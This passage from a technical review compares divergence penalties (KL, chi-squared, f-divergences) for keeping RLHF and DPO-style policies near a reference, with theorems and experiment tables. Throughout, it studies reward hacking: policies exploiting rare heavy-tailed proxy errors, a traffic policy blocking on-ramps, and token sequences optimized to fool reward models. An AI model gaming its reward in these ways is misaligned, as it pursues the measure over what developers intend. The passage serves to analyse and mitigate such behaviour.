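With the heavy tail, the logarithm of the density ratio grows far more slowly than t, while the share of responses shrinks as 1/t, so the KL penalty goes to zero. The same construction works for any c, so a policy can gain arbitrarily large proxy reward at a negligible KL. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true value as the reference, so the whole gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

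The χ² column grows instead, for a reason that underlies most of the guarantees in this area. Write r̄ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

gain in average reward = Σ π_ref (u − 1)(r − r̄) ≤ σ √χ².

The heavy tail in the table has a variance of σ² = 0.75, so any policy that gains 10 must have a χ² of at least 133. This protection requires finite variance. A tail of t^(−1.5) has infinite variance, and the construction at t = 1,000,000 then has a χ² of only 0.1.

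With a light tail, a limit on KL does limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, a KL penalty is enough for the optimal policy's true value to grow without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with true values between −1 and 1 receive an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others receive none. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. Yet almost all the highest-scoring responses are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push the average true value above 1. They think this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell under heavy optimization in earlier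 experiments, even though reward models look light-tailed.

The theorem shows that catastrophic policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both grow under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. Once the policy hacks occasionally, making each hack more extreme raises the reward a great deal and adds little KL. The policy can offset the added KL by giving up ordinary quality, which loses very little reward.

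### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama text is the more relevant test, because the theorem concerns responses that a plausible reference would write.

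Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an optimizer designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The χ² divergence would be almost 10^578. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

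There is little newer evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were built for. To study heavy tails, the researchers had to create them by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This exaggerates extremes without changing the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model to judge the results.

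With the exaggerated rewards, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy drifted under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and higher orders give even more weight to large density ratios.

A second experiment used an attack that searches for nonsensical token sequences with abnormally high scores. Under KL, the attacked reward model's scores kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both sets of scores levelled off. The upper tail of the rewards under KL was also heavier than a normal distribution's. But those rewards came from policies trained to attack the reward model, and the theorem concerns the tail of the reference's rewards. A tail can also be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be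 light in the theorem's sense.

Both experiments used β = 1 throughout, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders were also stricter penalties. Some of their advantage may come from that alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap on the Rényi divergence limits the reward gain even when the reward has a heavy tail of the form e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1. But their experiments subtract the divergence as a penalty, which is weaker than a cap. A policy that gives only responses with rewards above t gains about t and incurs a penalty of about β·t^θ, so the penalized objective grows without limit as t rises. A plain χ² penalty prevents this when the reward's variance σ² is finite, because the gain is at most σ√χ², and σ√χ² − βχ² never exceeds σ²/(4β).

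The same paper covers best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. This method has no penalty, but it can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference, which limits the gain to the order of (log n)^(1/θ).

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Tails are hard to measure, so a guarantee based on something developers can estimate would help. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. A proxy is r-correlated if the correlation is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference.

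In their traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Under normal driving, higher average speeds come with shorter commutes, but a policy that optimizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway move freely and the rest wait indefinitely.

The main theorem follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an uncorrelated error, also with standard deviation 1. The error's average can rise by at most √χ², so

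true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy has improved. Such a policy may not exist, and the theorem covers only policies that never do anything the reference never does.

The one-in-a-million response shows why KL cannot replace χ² in this bound. Suppose r = 0.9 and all of the error is on that response, where it equals about 1,000. The error's standard deviation under the reference is still 1. Suppose also that the response's true reward is average. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time gains 4.4 standard deviations of proxy reward and no true reward, at a KL of 0.08. The χ² bound guarantees a true gain of at least zero, which equals the actual gain.

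The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Because of the square root, this penalty is not an f-divergence. The marginal penalty for a response is proportional to u/√χ², so each extra unit of density ratio adds less to the penalty as the total drift grows.

In tasks with many steps, the choice of distributions to compare also matters. RLHF usually compares action distributions, the probabilities of the next action in a given state. The theorem requires occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions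 can give a general lower bound on the true gain. The two approaches coincide when a chatbot writes a single response and the whole response counts as one action, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both choices in five environments. In addition to traffic and diabetes, they used a pandemic simulation whose proxy reward omits political costs, RLHF with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, and a grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives each method's median true reward over five random seeds, at its best penalty weight. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

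| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
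| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward, no anchor | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Having an anchor matters far more than which anchor is used. Without one, the policy did much worse than the reference in every test. The next largest effect came from penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of in actions, especially for glucose, where action penalties did not improve on the reference.

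χ² beat KL in eight of 13 direct comparisons, including all four where the penalty covered states and actions, the setting closest to the theorem. KL won three of the five where the penalty covered only actions, by small margins, and had the best pandemic result of any anchor. It also had a better median on traffic when the penalty covered only states, though its results there varied greatly between seeds. For RLHF, χ² led by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the result is weak evidence for χ². χ² did vary less between seeds, however, and worked over a wider range of weights.

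These results also assume good tuning, since Laidlaw and colleagues picked each weight by the true reward it produced, which developers would not have. They also trained a discriminator network to estimate the density ratios, because nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in such environments. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out the tuning problem and report that the discriminator received too few updates. The policy still visited some states and actions that the reference never did, where the true ratio is infinite. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits and improved the worst-case results.

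Liu and colleagues also sharpened the theory. They look for the policy with the best true reward in the worst case, over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The g² appears because drift that raises the proxy leaves less room for error. In five environments, including RLHF, policies trained on this objective had similar true rewards to the earlier method and better worst-case rewards, as expected from training for the worst case. The correlation r remains a guess. The researchers know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and selected ones between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment.

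### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

A reward can also be wrong simply because there is too little data. In offline alignment, developers collect preference labels on responses from the reference and then train without collecting more. If a reward model's mean squared error under the reference is ε², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error under another policy to ε√C, where

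C = average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses = 1 + χ².

C is called the concentrability or coverage coefficient. The policy that gives the one-in-a-million response 1% of the time has C = 101, and one that always gives it has C = 1,000,000.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this connection to modify DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces the log u in DPO's loss with u + log u, which is the derivative of ½(u − 1)² + u log u. χPO therefore anchors the policy with both χ² and reverse KL. It also clips the difference between the two responses' terms at twice the largest possible reward.

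DPO needs an exact relation between the reward and the density ratio. Under χ² alone, the best policy can give a response zero probability, and lowering that response's reward further would then leave the policy unchanged. The KL part restores the relation by keeping every probability positive.

Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has to express a 90% preference, ignoring clipping. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, DPO must make the preferred one 3.5 billion times as likely as under the reference, while χPO needs a factor of only 20. But χPO can also keep the preferred response at its reference probability and make the rejected one about 1.3 billion times less likely. Compared with DPO, χPO's link therefore limits increases in probability much more strongly but hardly changes the limit on decreases.

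If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal density ratio is at most about 1 + R/β under the mixed anchor and about e^(R/β) under KL. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these upper limits are about 11 and 22,000. Both ratios have lower limits of order e^(−R/β).

Huang and colleagues' main guarantee for χPO is based on single-policy concentrability. For any comparison policy, if β is set suitably, the policy that χPO finds falls short of the comparison policy's reward by at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of labelled pairs and C is calculated for the comparison policy alone. χPO therefore needs about 10,000 times fewer labels to come within a given distance of the reward of the policy with C = 101 than of the one with C = 1,000,000. Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if that is not the comparison policy. In one constructed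 example, DPO's error shrinks only as 1/log n whatever the β, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. With a million labels, and ignoring constants, the errors would be about 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO.

The guarantee requires that the model can represent the optimal policy and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of the reward, and the best β depends on C, which developers don't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve single-policy concentrability for more general preferences.

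Their experiments compare the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with three seeds per setting:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. With longer training or a smaller β, DPO deteriorates much faster than χPO, partly because χPO adds a χ² penalty to DPO's KL penalty and so is stricter at the same β. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β or too much training, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

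### Collecting new feedback during training

Wu and colleagues extend the theory to online training under general f-divergences. They give a logarithmic bound on total shortfall and also propose a second way to choose which responses to label. This second method favours responses whose probabilities would change most if their estimated rewards changed, and with it the final policy's shortfall after T rounds shrinks as 1/T.

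That is faster than the 1/√n rate for χPO, but the two rates apply to different quantities. Huang and colleagues compare true rewards, whereas Wu and colleagues compare penalized objectives. Near the maximum of a penalized objective, a small change in the policy has almost no first-order effect, so the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the reward error.

The constant in these bounds is the largest value of 1/(u f″(u)), which is 1 for reverse KL. Adding chi-squared to reverse KL gives f(u) = (u − 1)² + u log u. The expression is then 1/(1 + 2u), which is below 1 and falls to 0.0005 at u = 1,000. Adding forward KL to reverse KL instead gives u/(1 + u), which is also below 1 and is smallest for dropped responses, where u is near 0. Both mixtures had smaller shortfalls than reverse KL in simulations with ten actions and a linear reward.

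However, the analysis assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, so that enough data would reveal it. Theories of this kind cover errors from limited data, but not a reward model that would still give the wrong responses higher scores after unlimited labelling, or labels based on the wrong criterion.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Liu and colleagues call their method robust. Like Beran's estimator, it has the best worst-case performance, but the worst case is over possible rewards instead of possible data.

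The counterpart of the influence function is therefore the effect of one mistaken reward on the policy. Suppose the reward model overrates the earlier one-in-a-million response by 1, with β = 0.1, χ² scaled as in the earlier table, and equal rewards for everything else. The response's probability rises to 2.2% under reverse KL and 0.001% under χ². If the error is 2, the probabilities are 99.8% and 0.002%. χ² is far less sensitive to reward errors because their effect on the density ratio is linear, rather than exponential as under reverse KL.

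But under χ², the effect still grows with the error until the policy gives only the affected response, which here takes an error of about 100,000. Neither anchor is redescending with respect to the reward, since a larger error never does less harm. Imitating an estimator that discards outliers would require changing the fit term so that it discounts implausibly high rewards. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but that clipping can introduce errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits.

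### When developers want a large change

χ² guards strongly against rare exploits, but the main objection to it is that it penalizes rare good answers in the same way, because a divergence depends only on probabilities and not on whether an answer is good. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem one time in a million, and developers want the policy to solve it half the time. That policy has a reverse KL of 6.2 and a χ² of 250,000.

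If a solution earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a reverse-KL anchor permits this at β = 0.07. A χ² anchor needs a β of about 0.000002, which would hardly protect anything else. On a prompt where the reference splits its probability equally between two answers, a reward difference of 0.000004 would be enough to eliminate the lower-reward one.

If the reference already solves the problem 10% of the time, raising that rate to 50% gives a χ² divergence of only 1.8. A χ² anchor therefore works well for training that makes existing abilities more reliable, but poorly for training meant to create new ones. Developers could keep each step small by updating the reference as the policy improves, but the guarantees would then apply only to each step and not to the total drift.

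The results of Laidlaw and colleagues fit this pattern, though KL has much the same difficulty. The best χ² anchor achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward for traffic and 86% for glucose, but only 16% for the pandemic, where the best KL anchor achieved 21%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) concludes that a divergence penalty needs a good enough reference or proxy to come near the best true reward, and proposes correcting the proxy instead.

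*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it does not overrate unfamiliar responses. A KL anchor greatly improved the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with the pessimistic one did better without the anchor. A pessimistic reward model can lower the score of a rare exploit without penalizing every rare response, provided it can distinguish exploits from other rare responses. However, it does not help preserve abilities that the reward never measured.

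## Experiments in preference optimization

An early comparison of divergences for aligning language models varied the fit term and left the target alone. Go and colleagues' method, f-DPG, starts from an explicit target distribution p, which reweights the texts of a pretrained model. Their targets took three forms:

- For a yes-or-no requirement, such as containing a certain word, p keeps only the texts that meet it, in their original proportions.
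- For a score r, p multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), which is also the target that RLHF with a reverse-KL penalty defines.
- For a requirement on the output as a whole, such as having more female than male pronouns in half of all biographies, p uses weights that produce the desired averages.

The policy generates texts, and training treats −f′(π/p) as the reward for each one. Up to a constant, this pseudo-reward is Lindsay's A(δ) with the target in place of the data, so the theory of outliers applies directly. One task was to make GPT-2 always use the word "Wikileaks", which it normally did in about eight texts per million. At the start of training, a text with that word was therefore 125,000 times as probable under the target as under the policy. Its pseudo-reward was ½ under total variation, 11 under Jensen–Shannon and 125,000 under forward KL, where a single such text can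 dominate a batch.

Go and colleagues found that forward KL did worse than every other divergence on the word tasks, even when they measured the distance to the target in forward KL. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse. On a sentiment task, reverse KL had the highest scores and the least variety. Total variation did badly when the policy started close to the target, because its pseudo-reward jumps between −½ and ½ there. Reverse KL was best at balancing gender in biographies. No divergence was best on every task, but Jensen–Shannon always gave one of the best compromises between meeting the requirement and keeping variety, and they recommended it as a default.

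They also tried a target that the policy could represent exactly. Reverse KL lost variety early in training and then recovered it, as the textbook rule implies, while forward KL still lagged. This suggests that noisy gradients held forward KL back more than the location of the optimum did. On the sentiment task, the ranking stayed much the same from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Kruszewski and colleagues later extended the method to the whole α scale between the two KLs.

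Jensen–Shannon's success here is evidence about the fit term, not the anchor.

### f-DPO

Wang and colleagues changed the anchor. Their method, f-DPO, extends DPO's substitution of density ratios for rewards to other divergences. By the optimality condition for a general f-divergence, every response that keeps some probability satisfies

r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ,

where λ is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels. A response that the best policy drops entirely can break this relation, because its reward may be lower than the formula gives. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy drops no response if f′ is invertible and undefined at u = 0. Putting r into the Bradley–Terry model then gives the f-DPO loss,

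−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ),

where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Both KLs, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences between the KLs meet the condition. Total variation and plain χ² do not, which is why χPO adds a KL term to χ². Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found the exact condition: provided f′ has a limit at zero, the loss is valid if and only if that limit is −∞. The generator f need not even be convex.

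Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. In their table, α runs from 0 for reverse KL to 1 for forward KL, the opposite of Kruszewski and colleagues' scale. Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses, so lower values mean more variety.

| Anchor | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
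| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

The accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points. The two ends of the table still differ clearly, but reverse KL leads Jensen–Shannon by only one pair, and forward KL's 54.3% is hardly distinguishable from guessing. The variety of forward KL's outputs may only mean that the model learned little and stayed close to where it started. DPO with a larger β might have had the same effect.

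On film reviews, with GPT-2-large and a sentiment classifier as the reward, f-DPO achieved more reward for a given divergence than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, even though PPO trained on the true reward. Subtracting a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from PPO's reward made training unstable, because those penalties varied over a much wider range than the reverse-KL penalty. Moving them into a separate loss term helped. Reverse KL again gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest.

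Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They prove that two models' expected calibration errors differ by at most 2√(2·KL), with a similar bound for Jensen–Shannon. Since a calibration error cannot exceed 1, the KL bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 0.125 nats, which is very little drift for a whole response. In their experiments, calibration worsened during training, but it worsened less when they raised β from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.9. This result is good evidence for using a stronger anchor, but it doesn't favor any particular divergence.

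### What the same β requires

Most of these comparisons used the same β for every divergence, but under the f-DPO loss, the same β has unequal effects across divergences. The table covers the case where β = 0.1 and the policy has to express a 90% preference by changing the probability of only one of the two responses. SquaredPO, in the last row, is Pipano and colleagues' own method, with f(u) = ½(log u)². The χPO row ignores clipping.

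| Anchor | Raise the preferred response | Or lower the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 3.5 billion times | 3.5 billion times |
| χPO | 20 times | 1.3 billion times |
| Jensen–Shannon | Impossible | 7 billion times |
| Forward KL | Impossible | 23 times |
| SquaredPO | Impossible | 10 times |

When f′ has a low ceiling, raising the preferred response's probability cannot be enough, so the rejected response's probability has to fall. Under forward KL, a 23-fold fall suffices, which is about 3% per token over 100 tokens, so the policy can satisfy the loss while barely changing. For forward KL to require the same 3.5-billion-fold fall as DPO, β would have to be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the ordinary search range of 0.01 to 1.

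*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) repeated the f-DPO comparison with its own code. Every run started from the same fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B and used the same β, learning rate and batch size. GPT-4 judged the outputs against the preferred responses in the HH dataset.

| Anchor | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.5% | 3.51 |
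| Forward KL | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| α = 0.1, the best of four values | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| χ², as in χPO | 53.5% | 2.37 |

Forward KL gained one point over no training, as expected from the small change it requires. The other differences are less certain. The win rates are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each comes from 200 comparisons and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. When Kim and colleagues tested the χ² anchor on a summarization task with the larger GPT-J, it won 46% of comparisons, compared with 47% for DPO.

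Pipano and colleagues used a more recent model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it to summarize Reddit posts. They kept β at 0.01, a common choice for DPO, and did not tune it for the other methods. The win rates are against the model before training:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

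After one pass over the training data, the three methods scored the same to within their errors of about one point, and none had clearly improved on the original model. They also scored almost the same on two general benchmarks. After four passes, DPO had seriously damaged the model, while SquaredPO had hardly harmed it. But at β = 0.01, DPO reaches a 90% preference only when the ratio of the two responses' probabilities changes by a factor of about 10⁹⁵, while SquaredPO needs the rejected response's probability to fall only 55-fold. The experiment therefore compares a very weak anchor with a much stronger one. Like the earlier tests of χPO, it shows that the method tolerates a badly chosen β, not that it produces a better model when β is well tuned.

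### Falling probabilities for preferred responses

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with the rejected one, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In Pipano and colleagues' experiments, 99.6% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass of DPO training became less likely again in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but by less.

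Pipano and colleagues also prove that an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same f-DPO loss as one whose penalty covers every possible response. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has stayed near the reference on responses outside the dataset, whatever the divergence.

They also argue that displacement depends on where f has its minimum. The minimum of u log u is at u = 1/e. They show that if some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as a labelled response's, an optimal policy under the restricted penalty gives that labelled response at most 37% of its reference probability. They recommend generators with a minimum at u = 1 or above. However, u log u − u + 1 has its minimum at u = 1 and gives the same KL divergence and the same DPO loss as u log u, so the location of the minimum cannot be what distinguishes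 one loss from another.

The slope of f′ is a better explanation. SquaredPO's f′ is (log u)/u, which changes very steeply when u is small, so when a response's probability has fallen far, a small recovery lowers the loss a great deal. f′ peaks at u = e and then declines toward zero, so the loss doesn't reward making a preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference. A generator that works well in f-DPO can still be a poor explicit penalty. If developers subtracted the same divergence from a reward in reinforcement learning, the marginal penalty on an exploit would fall as the exploit became more common beyond that point.

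### f-PO

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, returned to the fit term. They keep the optimal policy that reverse-KL-regularized RLHF defines and vary the divergence that brings the trained policy toward it. With only two labelled responses per prompt, this reduces to comparing two probabilities: the policy's implied preference, σ(g), and the label, which they smooth to slightly less than 1. Here g is DPO's margin,

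g = β log u_w − β log u_l.

One direction of the KL gives back DPO, and the other gives an existing method called EXO.

With Pythia 2.8B on HH, the best version of f-PO used an α-divergence with α = 0.1. It beat the dataset's preferred responses 56% of the time, compared with 37% for DPO and 51% for EXO, but the DPO and EXO figures came from an earlier paper. When Kim and colleagues trained DPO and f-PO from the same starting model, the α-divergence won 52% of the time and DPO 48.5%, so the lead over DPO shrank from 19 points to 3.5. The two papers used somewhat different data, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the original gap came from the DPO baseline. Kim and colleagues also found that every f-PO version they tried had lower entropy than DPO.

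Han and colleagues also tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and had the best result on 16 of 20 measures. They searched over α and reported the best value, but copied the baseline results from another paper. These runs used the margin from SimPO, which has no reference model, so they had no anchor.

Other methods implicitly use a divergence in the fit term. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes KTO, BCO and KLDO, three alternatives to DPO, as estimating the total variation, Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences, respectively, between preferred and rejected responses.

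### How a flipped label affects DPO

Preference labels contain mistakes, and a flipped label is contaminated data in the ordinary statistical sense. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, analysed its effect with the influence function. Apart from a factor that is the same for all pairs, the influence of a flipped pair is the gradient of its loss. For DPO, this is proportional to

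σ(−g) · (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)),

so σ(−g) measures how hard the pair pulls on the policy. Suppose the policy has correctly learned to prefer one response with 99% confidence. A correctly labelled copy of the pair then has a pull of 0.01. A flipped copy has a pull of 0.99, as much as 99 correct ones. As the policy becomes more confident, the flipped copy's pull approaches 1 and never declines. DPO therefore resembles the median, in that a bad observation has a bounded influence but never loses it.

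Fujisawa and colleagues show that four variants of DPO, including three designed for noisy labels, also do not redescend. The simplest correction, cDPO, assumes that a fraction c of labels is wrong and mixes in the loss for the opposite label, which lowers the limit from 1 to 1 − c. A debiased version, rDPO, raises it to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c), or 1.125 when c is 0.1.

### Hölder-DPO

Minimizing the DPO loss is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence from the distribution of the labels to the policy's implied preferences. Fujisawa and colleagues replace this KL with a member of the Hölder family and call the result Hölder-DPO. The member they use is the density power divergence, with γ as its tuning parameter, and the loss for each pair is

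γ σ(g)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) σ(g)^γ.

Differentiating this gives a pull of γ(1 + γ) σ(g)^γ σ(−g)². The factor σ(g)^γ is the policy's own probability for the label, raised to a power, and it vanishes as the label becomes implausible. At their default of γ = 2, the pulls are:

| Margin g | Probability the policy gives the label | DPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.993 | 0.0003 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.07 |
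| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.0003 |

Every pair starts with g = 0 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. The policy then moves toward the majority of labels, and pairs that disagree with the majority lose influence. The method cannot distinguish a flipped label from a correct one that contradicts the rest of what the policy has learned, so it may also ignore rare but valid preferences.

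f-PO already had a redescending property for α between 0 and 1 before Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa and colleagues describe as the first alignment loss with a provable one. Their analysis does not include f-PO. Without label smoothing, f-PO's pull is σ(g)^(1−α) σ(−g)/α. At α = 0.1, the pull on a pair with g = −5 is only 4% of the pull at g = 0.

A divergence known for robustness in one setting isn't always robust in another. Kim and colleagues' best method, which had a 57% win rate in the comparison above, uses a divergence named after Basu, one of the inventors of the density power divergence. They apply it to a ratio of preference probabilities, which makes the pull grow exponentially as g becomes more negative. With their parameter λ set to ½, a flipped pair at g = −5 pulls about 450 times as hard as under DPO.

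### Finding the mislabelled pairs

If flipped pairs have no influence, the trained policy should match only the clean share of the data, 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the policy's probabilities by an extra factor ξ and find the ξ that fits best, so that 1 − ξ estimates the share of flipped labels. The γ-divergence could not provide this estimate because it ignores overall scale. They then flag that share of the pairs, choosing those with the lowest σ(g), without needing a clean validation set.

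Their formula for ξ simplifies to

ξ = mean(σ) · mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ)),

with the averages taken over all pairs. If 20% of the pairs have σ near 0 and the rest share a single value, ξ is 0.8, which is correct. But the formula treats any variation in confidence as contamination. If half the pairs have σ = 0.9 and half are close calls with σ = 0.5, the estimate at γ = 2 is 13% flipped labels even if every label is right.

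The main experiments used ten random seeds, β = 0.1 and γ = 2. In one, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, of which the researchers flipped between 10% and 40% at random. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every level of noise, and its estimates of the noise were accurate up to 20%. With 40% flipped, the results depended on γ:

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share flipped | Flagged pairs that were really flipped |
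|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The method therefore found about 55% of the flipped pairs at γ = 2 and about 86% at γ = 6. Classical users of the density power divergence avoid values above 1 because of efficiency losses, but those losses were for problems like estimating a normal mean, not for choices between two responses.

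On a cleaned-up version of HH, Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates with both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and it detected flipped pairs almost perfectly. On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model won 63.1% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% when trained with DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%.

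On the original HH data, without added flips, the method estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method, and plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data. In many of the removed pairs, both responses gave information in reply to a harmful request. Those pairs look more like comparisons without a good answer than like flipped labels. Removing them may leave fewer examples about harmful requests, which a win rate for general quality would not show.

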